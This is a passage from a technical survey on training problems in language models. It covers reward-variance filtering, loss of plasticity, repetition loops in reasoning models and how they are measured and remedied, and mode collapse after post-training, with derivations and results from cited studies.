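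They also trained separate Sokoban agents on only a quarter of the prompts at each step. Agents trained on the prompts with the most varied rewards succeeded 21.1% of the time and had a mutual-information estimate of 0.95. Agents trained on the prompts with the least varied rewards succeeded 11.0% of the time and had an estimate of 0.73. This is better evidence than the correlation because they controlled which prompts each agent learned from.

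The remedy is again to favour prompts with varied rewards. At each step, the software ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. The K2 Team's practice of discarding groups with equal rewards is a milder version of this. When a 3-billion-weight model was trained with PPO, filtering raised its best Sokoban score from 12.9% to 28.9% and its average over four tasks by 6.9 percentage points.

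Filtering can also discard useful data. With GRPO on FrozenLake, it lowered the best score by 3 points in the main comparison. Filtering works best when some prompts have much more varied rewards than others, which a team can check on a single batch before training. It stopped helping when FrozenLake's moves became almost entirely random, because the rewards then varied by chance.

### Loss of plasticity

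Earlier work on deep reinforcement learning, much of it with agents that played video games, described another way learning can stall, called loss of plasticity. As an agent improves, it reaches new situations, so its training data changes. After long training on this shifting data, a network can learn new things more slowly than a freshly initialised one.

One mechanism involves ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. If an update makes a unit's input negative for every example, the unit's gradient is also zero, and training cannot easily reactivate it. As more units become inactive, less of the network can adapt. Large weights have a similar effect, because a step of a given size changes them proportionally less. Researchers responded by periodically resetting some layers or reinitialising inactive units. The SwiGLU units in many current language models do not shut off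 so sharply, so inactive units may matter less in those models.

When a policy stops improving, a short supervised test can help show whether it has lost plasticity or lacks useful rewards. The test trains the policy on worked examples, so the training signal doesn't depend on the model's own attempts. If the policy learns new examples about as fast as the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began, its weights can still adapt, and the problem is more likely to be the rewards or a lack of exploration. If it learns much more slowly, loss of plasticity is a serious possibility.

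## Repetition loops in generated text

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied repetition loops in reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

### Choosing a test for loops

Looser tests for looping can give false alarms. When the researchers counted a response as looping if any ten-token sequence appeared in it ten times, the measured rate for the model QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%. They read the extra responses and found nearly all were harmless, such as a calculation that kept reusing a long expression.

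The strict test can miss long cycles. A repeated 30-token sentence meets it after 600 tokens, but a repeated 1,000-token argument needs about 19,000, and responses were limited to 30,000. The test also misses loops in which the wording changes. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) calls it "doom looping" when a model spends thousands of tokens rephrasing one uncertain fact.

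For shorter outputs, such as tables and lists, Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, looked for a span of at least four tokens that occurs at least five times in a row, with the repeats covering at least 60 tokens in total. A repeated 30-token sentence meets this test after only 150 tokens.

A test for repetition loops needs enough samples to catch loops that occur only some of the time. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself in none of three attempts at a long Chinese task, but in two of ten. A model that loops 20% of the time has about a 50% chance of producing no loops in three attempts, and an 11% chance in ten.

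All these tests look for repetition within one answer, so they don't detect mode collapse, in which separate answers resemble one another.

### Which models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1. The table shows some of the results at temperature 0.

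| Model | Weights | Responses that looped |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 4% |

Larger models looped less within each family, and every model looped less as the temperature rose. The OpenThinker3 models were trained by distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to reproduce the output of a larger teacher, in this case QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so the gap between the student's 30% and the teacher's 4% points to errors in what the student learned.

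Models also looped more often on harder problems. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared how often it looped at temperature 0. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest.

Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text." This happened more on easy problems because the models solved those more often.

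### When the useful step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways learning errors could cause loops. In one, the student model can't identify the step that would make progress, but it can easily restate something or start again.

Suppose at some point the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. The correct step is one of five, depending on the problem. All five are equally common in the training data, and the student can't infer from the context which one applies, so it has to use the same probabilities every time.

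Let $p$ be the teacher's probability of restating, $n$ the number of possible correct steps, $q_0$ the student's probability of restating and $q_i$ its probability of taking step $i$. The student's average loss is

$$-p\ln q_0 \;-\; \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q_i$$

This is smallest when the student's probabilities match how often each action occurs overall:

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

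With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the student gives each possible step a probability of 0.14, while restating the fact still has 0.3. Greedy decoding would move forward on the teacher, but on the student it restates the fact. This returns the student to the same choice, so it restates the fact again. With two possible steps, each would get 0.35 and the student would move forward, but with three or more, restating is the most likely option.

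The researchers tested this with a small map puzzle in which a path led from a start to a junction with five branches, one of which ended at the goal. They trained a transformer with about 85 million weights on walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of puzzles, whereas choosing a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the branches were shorter, the model learned to pick the right one and the loops disappeared.

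OpenThinker3-1.5B showed a similar pattern in a real response to an AIME problem, which pairs up twelve letters to make two-letter words, each in alphabetical order. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept repeating that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. The researchers stopped the response just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from this student model and its teacher at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight in one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. This fits the explanation well, though nobody can list all the possible next steps in a real proof and measure their probabilities.

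### When the same error comes back

Loops can also arise when every choice is easy to learn. In another version of the puzzle, the training walks chose each branch with a probability of 20% and returned to the start after a wrong choice. The model typically learned these probabilities to within about five percentage points.

These errors mattered because the most probable branch stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, compared with the 20% expected by chance. With greedy decoding, the model therefore kept going down the same wrong branch. It entered the branch it chose most often almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of puzzles. At every temperature tested above zero, it succeeded about 99% of the time.

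The second most probable branch also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never chooses that branch, which suggests that the model was not simply copying its own last choice.

In another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B left out the last digit of a number in a sum, which led to a contradiction. It restarted the argument, made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several more times. When the researchers sampled from the point of the first contradiction, the student corrected the mistake in 19 of 50 continuations and the teacher in all 50. The teacher did so much better that the student's errors can't have been small, so this case probably combines both explanations.

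### Why loops persist

Once a loop has started, each repetition makes the next one more likely. Chen and Wang repeated sentences and short pieces of structured text up to 200 times and measured the probability that 11 models assigned to continuing the repetition. By the end, the typical log-odds, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ for a token with probability $q$, ranged from 6 to 18 across models.

The probability of generating another full copy is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. At log-odds of 6, each token has a probability of 99.75%, so a 20-token sentence has a 95% chance of repeating and would repeat about 20 more times on average. At log-odds of 18, it would repeat about three million more times on average.

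Very few looping examples in the training data may be enough to cause repetition loops. Pipis and colleagues added circular walks to the training data for their puzzle, at a rate of one in a thousand. The model behaved almost normally at first, but after it had returned to the start several times, the probability of another return rose towards 1.

Even a better model can keep looping when it continues text that already contains a long loop. In the problem about digits, the student later checked the same sums over and over. When QwQ-32B took over from that point with greedy decoding, all five of its continuations also looped.

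The sampling software can remove a model's remaining chance of leaving a repetition loop. Ari Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to these loops in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), which showed that always seeking the most probable text made language models repetitive. They proposed top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough to reach a total probability of $p$. With $p = 0.9$, a token with a probability of 90% or more becomes the only candidate. In Chen and Wang's test, this made it impossible to leave the loop in 71–100% of the repeated texts, depending on the model.

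Top-p is not the main cause of these loops, though. At temperature 0.6, Qwen3-4B produced 59 endless loops in 360 structured outputs with its recommended settings and 53 with no tokens removed. Keeping every token gives the model a tiny chance of escaping a loop, but that makes little difference if it reaches the output limit first.

### Training data or copying circuits

Researchers disagree about why language models tend to repeat themselves. One explanation is repetition in the training text. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) sorted five datasets by the share of word pairs that repeat and trained separate GPT-2 models on the more and less repetitive parts. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text and amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

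Li and colleagues also tested cause and effect. During training, they randomly hid repeated phrases from the attention layers, a method called repetition dropout. On Wikipedia text, this lowered the share of repeated word pairs in the output from 47% to 10%. Hiding the same number of random words lowered it only to 38%. (Human text had about 4%.)

The other explanation is that repetition loops come from circuits that copy text, especially induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. After "the red door … the red", an induction head makes "door" more likely. This helps the model follow examples in a prompt, but once the text is looping, it makes further repetition more likely.

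Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, switched off induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B just as repetition began. Disabling the top 3% sharply reduced repetition, but disabling more brought some of it back, and disabling random heads also reduced it somewhat. Induction heads clearly contribute to repetition, but the effect isn't specific to them. Disabling the top 3% also lowered the share of patterns the model recognized in a test by 53–77 percentage points.

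Experiments that switch off attention heads are easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that a common way of switching off one head removes a mixture of many heads. On a copying task, the five heads that seemed most important under this method were all different from the five found with a corrected method. Doan and colleagues avoided this mistake by setting the heads' attention weights to zero. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, made a stronger case that induction heads cause repetition, but the paper was withdrawn in December 2025 and is best not used as evidence.

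Identical loops can have different causes. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared loops that arose after ordinary text with loops induced by putting two copies of a sentence in the prompt. Some attention heads were active in only one of the two cases. Two others were active in both, but after ordinary text they reached full strength only once the output contained a couple of repetitions. This suggests that copying circuits often sustain a loop that something else started.

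The two explanations are compatible, because a network has to learn its copying circuits from data. Repetition dropout hides the examples from which the network would learn to copy, so the method's success doesn't favour either explanation.

#### The cross-model census

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models to address the dispute. The test starts with two random tokens and repeatedly adds the most probable next token, showing the model only the last two tokens at each step. Some runs reach a token that is its own most probable successor, and that token then repeats forever. Zúñiga counted how many of 96 starts ended this way.

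Seven of the models had trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. In the two Pythia models, 43% and 46% of starts ended in a token that repeated forever. In the other five, at most 5% did. One of those five, GPT-Neo, is a transformer from the same laboratory as Pythia, so neither the training text nor the type of network explains the difference. Larger GPT-Neo models often reached a line break, as Pythia did, but usually continued with other tokens.

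The census therefore shows that training text and model size don't fully determine this kind of repetition. It can't refute Li and colleagues' experiment, because Vera Zúñiga didn't change any model's training data and the models differed in other ways, such as their optimisers and how they split text into tokens. It also isn't evidence for induction heads, which have almost nothing to copy when the input is only two tokens. The results may not carry over to ordinary use, since adding nine tokens of context can completely change a model's result.

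### Raising the temperature

Raising the sampling temperature is the easiest remedy, and developers of reasoning models commonly recommend it. The model eventually samples a different continuation and leaves the loop. However, this doesn't restore efficient reasoning, for the reason shown in the example with five possible steps.

| Temperature | Restates the fact | Takes the correct step |
|---|---|---|
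| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% |

Raising the temperature can even out the student's probabilities, but it adds no information about which step is correct. Even at an extremely high temperature, each of the six actions would have a probability of about 17%, whereas the teacher takes the correct step 70% of the time at temperature 1. If every wrong choice eventually led back to the same point, the teacher would need 1.4 tries on average and the student 7.1.

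The map puzzle gave a similar result. In a version whose training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the trained model averaged 67 steps at temperature 1, compared with 25 for a model that had learned the probabilities perfectly. The trained model reached the goal 72% of the time, while the perfect model nearly always did. In the puzzle where the model made only small recurring errors, it needed no more steps than a perfect one. Raising the temperature is thus a good remedy when the learned probabilities are nearly right. OpenThinker3's responses stayed much longer than its teacher's even after the loops had gone, which suggests its learned probabilities had larger errors.

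High temperatures can also make the output worse. With Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and Wang eliminated endless loops in structured outputs by sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens removed, but the model then produced 47% of the requested items, down from 66%. Qwen3-4B produced slightly more items at the same setting, so each model is worth testing on its intended task.

### Repetition penalties

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A fixed penalty often fails because the probability of repeating keeps growing. With top-p at 0.9, a token whose original probability reaches 98.5% is still the only candidate after 2 is subtracted from its logit. A penalty that increases each time the token is used eventually breaks the loop, provided the software counts its uses over enough of the text.

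Strong penalties also suppress repetition that the text needs. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports that a common type of penalty, set to 1.15, reduced loops in several cases and did not affect programming. At 1.30, 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax.

A popular method called DRY penalises a token for extending a passage that has already appeared, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. To protect formatting, DRY stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. Structured data is full of these characters, so its loops often contain only short matches and get a small penalty. Chen and Wang found that 61% of the loops they tested persisted when the longest stretch without such a character was six tokens, compared with 0.2% when it was eight.

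They therefore added a penalty based on how many times the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens. With their settings, the penalty starts at 0.8 and triples with each further repetition, to 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6. The table shows how many of 1,800 structured outputs from five models ended in a loop at the length limit.

| Sampling method | Endless loops | Accuracy on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
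| Recommended settings | 319 | Baseline |
| DRY | 150 | 2.5 to 14.2 points lower |
| DRY with the count penalty | 0 | About the same as DRY |
| Count penalty alone | 1 | About the same as the baseline |

DRY lowers accuracy because mathematical working often needs to repeat expressions. The count penalty alone works better for reasoning, but combining it with DRY produced more of the requested items in lists and tables. Both penalties interfere when a user wants exact repetition.

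Changing the model's internal activity has the same problem. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that suppressing certain internal features of Qwen3-8B reduced repetition, but the same features were active when the model correctly repeated a user's question. Doan and colleagues had more success switching off 250 neurons in the middle layers, which reduced repetition and lowered scores on their pattern test by at most 7 percentage points.

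### Training against repetition

Unlikelihood training, which Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the loss for giving probability to tokens that have already appeared. If $C$ is the set of earlier tokens, excluding the correct next one, the loss at each position is

$$-\ln p(\text{correct token}) - \alpha\sum_{c\in C}\ln\big(1-p(c)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. An earlier token with a probability of 10% adds $0.11\alpha$, and one with 90% adds $2.3\alpha$.

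In Li and colleagues' comparison, this lowered the share of repeated word pairs only from 47% to 37%, though it didn't make the model's predictions worse. Repetition dropout reduced repetition much more but raised perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3. Some repetition in ordinary text is informative, since a word central to the subject is likely to come up again. The comparison used small GPT-2 models with greedy decoding, so it is weak evidence about how either method would affect a modern reasoning model.

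Fine-tuning on clean examples is simpler. In *One Byte, One Token*, 200 long examples without loops lowered the repetition rate on the Chinese task from 20% to 0%. Training on 169 or 218 pairs of good and bad responses did not cure it. The report still lists repetition as an unsolved problem for the model overall. (If a faulty reward pays for repetition, the reward itself needs fixing.)

For distilled models, Pipis and colleagues suggest adding short hints to the teacher's reasoning where the student's loss is high. In the example with five possible steps, a hint that narrowed them to two would raise the probability of each from 0.14 to 0.35, enough for greedy decoding to move forward. A hint that identified the correct step would give that step the full 0.7, which no sampling setting can do.

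Another option is to choose training examples in which a failure is followed by a new approach. In the map puzzle, the researchers lowered the probability of each branch by 0.1 once a walk had visited it. The trained model reached the goal in every puzzle with greedy decoding and never took the same branch twice. The researchers have not yet tried either idea on a full-size reasoning model, where it is much harder to tell whether a new line of argument really differs from the last one.

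## Loss of variety after post-training and after training on model outputs

A model can write fluently and without loops, yet give almost the same answer every time. This is called mode collapse, and it mostly develops in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times to invent a random person with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The model named more than 10% of these people Astrid.

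### Measuring variety

The simplest measure is the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If the model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, this collision probability is

$$C = \sum_y \pi(y)^2$$

and $1/C$ is the effective number of answers. A 60/40 split between two answers has a collision probability of 0.52, or 1.9 effective answers. A 99/1 split has 1.02.

Two long texts almost never match exactly, so researchers usually score how similar they are. One common method is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and average the distance between pairs of embeddings.

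Variety among answers to the same prompt can differ from variety across prompts. If a model always tells one particular joke about coffee and another about cats, its answers vary across the two prompts but not within either. If a model picks one of twenty stock plots for every story, whatever the subject, its answers look varied on one prompt but repetitive across a hundred. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) measured both kinds of variety, using 32 answers to each of 300 training prompts, and found that both fell during reinforcement learning.

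Counting distinct words and phrases can be misleading, because a model's stories can become more similar in meaning while their wording becomes more varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models. On a story-writing task, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in one finished model, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

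*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) scores the variety of a set of answers without using embeddings. A base model reads the answers one after another, and if they resemble each other, the later ones become easier to predict. Random text would stay hard to predict, so the method also multiplies the score by a measure of how plausible each answer is. On sets of human-written answers, the score separated varied sets from repetitive ones with up to 84.6% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for an embedding method. The plausibility correction is imperfect, since with one base model a set of scrambled answers scored higher than a coherent set.

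### Why grading single answers misses the loss

The average score of a model's answers is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ and $r(y)$ is that answer's score. If two answers both score 1, the average is 1 whether the model gives each half the time or always gives the same one, so grading answers one at a time can't distinguish these models, however many are graded.

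Stories from the finished Olmo 3 models beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories in 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

Giving a model several attempts at a hard problem can reveal some of the lost variety. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and another always solves 60% of problems and never solves the rest. The second model does better with one attempt, but with eight attempts the first solves 99.6% of problems and the second still solves 60%. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *The Choice of Divergence* that reinforcement learning often raises single-attempt accuracy but lowers success over many attempts. This test can miss lost variety on easier problems, because a model that repeats one correct answer passes every time.

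### The target of KL-regularised training

Reinforcement learning on human preferences usually maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model before this stage:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

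$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\pi^*(y) - \beta\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is exactly $\pi^*$. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model but has the same optimum.

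For any two answers, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose two answers start out equally probable and one scores 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.02$, the better answer becomes $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as the other, so it gets 99.3% of their combined probability. With $\beta = 0.1$ it would get 73%, and with $\beta = 0.001$ it would be about $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other.

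*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. That is correct but helps little in practice, since a user would have to ask about 150 times to see an answer with a probability of 0.7%.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself produces the collapse, which would occur even with perfect optimisation. A weak penalty turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. When rewards are equal, as they are for correct answers to a mathematics problem, the exponential factor is 1, so an answer that started 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer whatever the value of $\beta$.

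The argument depends on the settings, which the paper's title doesn't mention. With a stronger penalty or similar starting probabilities, the same objective can have a varied optimum. The argument also describes where training would end, and a short run may stop well before that point.

Real runs can also lose more variety than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight model to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

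Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reason, which resembles the feedback behind entropy collapse. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the log-ratio of two answers with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ and advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

If two answers have equal, positive advantages, the more common one becomes more likely relative to the other. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 30% and 20% and a wrong answer with 50%. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the split between the correct answers has gone from 60/40 to about 83/17. When the wrong answer reaches 0.1%, the split is about 93/7.

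A run that converged to $\pi^*$ would restore the original ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable whatever the KL penalty. However, a weak penalty pulls the model back towards that ratio only weakly.

### Majority preferences and typical text

The reward itself can favour common answers. If a share $q$ of raters prefers one of two responses, a reward model trained on pairwise choices learns a reward gap of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ between them. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) calculate that if 80% of people prefer one response and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model raises the 4:1 odds to the tenth power and gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

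Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add that raters also prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward as true quality plus a bonus for text that the base model finds probable:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

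If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, the exponent is 4, and a 60/40 split between two equally good answers becomes 0.6⁴ to 0.4⁴, or about 84/16. The bias breaks ties in favour of the answer that was already more common, as a low sampling temperature would.

The researchers tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The responses in each pair had the same rating for correctness. Raters found the more typical response more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality.

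This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but the more typical of two equally correct responses may also have been clearer. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole response, so putting 0.57 into the exponent would not predict how much variety a model will lose.

### Which stage loses the variety

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The table shows changes in the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's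 average distance.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Models trained with the same sequence of methods lost variety at different stages, which suggests that the data matters as much as the method. Retraining on broader data recovered a median of 40% of the variety that the fine-tuned Think model had lost. The comparison can't separate the effect of broader data from the effects of other differences, such as the format of the answers.

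Reinforcement learning is not always harmless, despite the result in the last row. On creative writing, the RL-Zero models kept nearly all the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons with it, because none of their rewards were for writing stories. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct model's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's variety.

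Khoriaty and colleagues found a steadier decline in the older OLMo-2 model with 7 billion weights. Its score fell after supervised fine-tuning and fell further after both DPO and reinforcement learning. The loss therefore doesn't come from the same stage in every model, so a team has to measure each checkpoint to find where its own model lost variety.

### Fine-tuning can also leave a model too varied

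Supervised fine-tuning has no built-in preference for a single answer, since its loss favours the proportions in the training data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (September 2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare the model's collision probability with that of the people or data it should imitate:

$$R = \frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{target})}$$

The model is too uniform if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1. If 80% of people give one answer and 20% another, their collision probability is 0.68. A model that splits 95/5 has a ratio of 1.33, and one that splits 60/40 has a ratio of 0.76.

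If $p$ is the target distribution and $b$ is the average error of models fitted to different samples of data, the expected ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{\text{variance} + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p\cdot b}{C(\text{target})}$$

Variance between fits and squared error always make the model more uniform, but the last term can outweigh them. In the 60/40 example, $b$ is −0.2 for the common answer and +0.2 for the rare one, so the squared error adds 0.08 and the last term subtracts 0.24.

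Small transformers trained on invented languages, whose true probabilities the researchers knew, were sometimes too uniform and sometimes too varied. Three of four existing chat models were too uniform when answering opinion surveys, with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, where a ratio above 1 means too little variety. On programming problems, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 compared with human solutions, so some models were more varied than the programmers. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the typical ratio towards 1, whether it started above or below.

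Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model})}$. This bound is weak when many answers are valid. For example, with 50 equally common answers, $C$ is 0.02, but a KL divergence of only 0.01 allows a gap of 0.1, which could leave the model with as few as eight effective answers.

These results fit the Olmo 3 findings. A model that closely copies two teacher models will have about as little variety as they do, so fine-tuning can match its target and still remove most of the base model's variety.

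### When narrowing is useful

Many questions have only one right answer, so any variety in the final answers comes from errors. On GSM8K, the Olmo 3 Think model answered 93% of problems correctly on one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. Losing the variety of wrong answers is a large part of that improvement.

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only, to estimate how much of the loss was a loss of valid answers. On instruction-following tasks, 83% of the loss remained, so the models had lost valid alternatives. On a set of short programming tasks, only 38% remained.

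Following the majority also helps when disagreement is mostly noise. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, probably often by mistake. A model that reproduced every disagreement would also reproduce any mistakes. The case for variety is much stronger when people hold settled but different views, when several answers are equally good, or when repeated attempts need to try different methods.

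A narrow default can also be acceptable if users can override it, but training can make it harder to override. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned models towards one side of cultural differences such as individualism and collectivism. The models soon took that side on nearly all unseen questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the opposite side when told to, mainly because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the default unchanged. Anyone who narrows a model on purpose should therefore also test whether it still follows instructions to answer differently.

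### Recovering variety from a finished model

As with repetition loops, raising the temperature can make the text worse. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a DPO-trained model at temperature 1.4 filled part of a two-sentence story with fragments of computer code.

Verbalized sampling instead changes the prompt to ask for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. A collapsed model's most likely reply to "tell me a joke" is one particular joke, but its most likely reply to this request is a list of different ones. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the average variety score rose from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems, from 22.2 to 34.7 for stories and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones.

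Asking for five jokes without probabilities raised the score from 30.0 to 58.8, so most of the gain for jokes came from requesting a list. For poems, the plain list scored only 18.3. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage in asking for probabilities. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers to simple questions, it covered 89.8% of the valid answers with a plain request for all of them and 84.3% with verbalized sampling. It is sensible to try the plain list first.

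Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot solve the problem alone, because the collapse is in the weights. They base this on the finding that switching off the Think models' written reasoning recovered no variety on nearly all tasks. But that is only one possible change, and the success of list prompts suggests that the weights often retain alternatives that an ordinary request does not bring out.

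### Changing the training

Several methods alter what the training aims for. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts, one that rewards entropy with weight $\alpha$ and one that keeps the text plausible to the reference model with weight $\beta$. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, an 80/20 preference stays 80/20. In practice, quality fell when $\alpha$ was high, and a setting between ordinary training and full proportionality worked best.

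GX-Chen and colleagues' method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of good answers that are rare. It picks a common good answer $z$ and gives every answer above a quality threshold the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ then cancels in the optimum, so all these answers become equally probable. For example, with a 60/40 split and $\beta = 0.02$, the rarer answer needs only 0.008 extra reward. On creative questions, MARA produced 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, depending on the form of penalty, compared with 3.9 for the ordinary method it modified, but an embedding measure showed no improvement.

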